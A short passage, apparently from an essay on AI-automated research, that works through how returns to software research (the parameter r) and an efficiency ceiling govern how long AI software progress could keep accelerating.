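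Automated research could soon become very slow even if AI software is nowhere near its limit. A trillionfold improvement is about 40 doublings. If the first doubling takes a month and r stays at 0.7, all 40 take about 35,000 years. They take 40 months if r stays at 1, and less than six months if it stays at 1.4.

The ceiling does affect how long acceleration can last, because r must reach zero there. If r started at 1.4 and fell by the same amount with each doubling until it reached zero after 40, it would drop below 1 after about 11 doublings. Those doublings would take less than six months and make the software nearly 3,000 times as efficient, but most of the 40 doublings would still remain. Burtsev similarly finds that acceleration must end before a technology reaches its ceiling if difficulty rises without limit near the ceiling but the strength of feedback does not. A new kind of AI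 could raise the ceiling and start another period of acceleration, but researchers would have to find it first.
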